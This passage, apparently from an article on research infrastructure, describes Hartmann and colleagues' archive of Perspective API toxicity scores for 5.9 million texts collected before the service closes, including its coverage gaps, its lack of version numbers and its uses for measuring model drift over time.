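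The mechanism is plausible, and Google and DeepMind have both reported filtering training data with Perspective. How much damage it did is unclear. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative. The survey also assigns each paper a single use, so it doesn't show how many models went through both steps.

Their archive of scores for 5.9 million texts will let researchers check some of this after Perspective closes. It includes RealToxicityPrompts, HateCheck and Civil Comments, which makes up almost a third of the records. Perspective failed to score about 4 percent of the texts, mostly in languages it doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. The archive contains six attribute scores for each text but not the texts themselves, which users must get from the original datasets. Some social media posts may no longer be available.

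Many of the datasets have human labels, so a researcher can score them with a new service and match its cut-offs to Perspective's long after 2026. The cut-offs will match Perspective as it was between 22 May and 28 August 2026, when Hartmann and colleagues collected the scores. Perspective gives no version number, so they recorded the time of each query. Researchers can't use these scores to reproduce a study from 2019, but they can use them to measure how far the model has changed since then. RealToxicityPrompts, for example, now has scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026 for the same sentences. For most other texts, the older scores survive only if someone saved them. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions for each language, which would allow researchers to calculate the missing scores.
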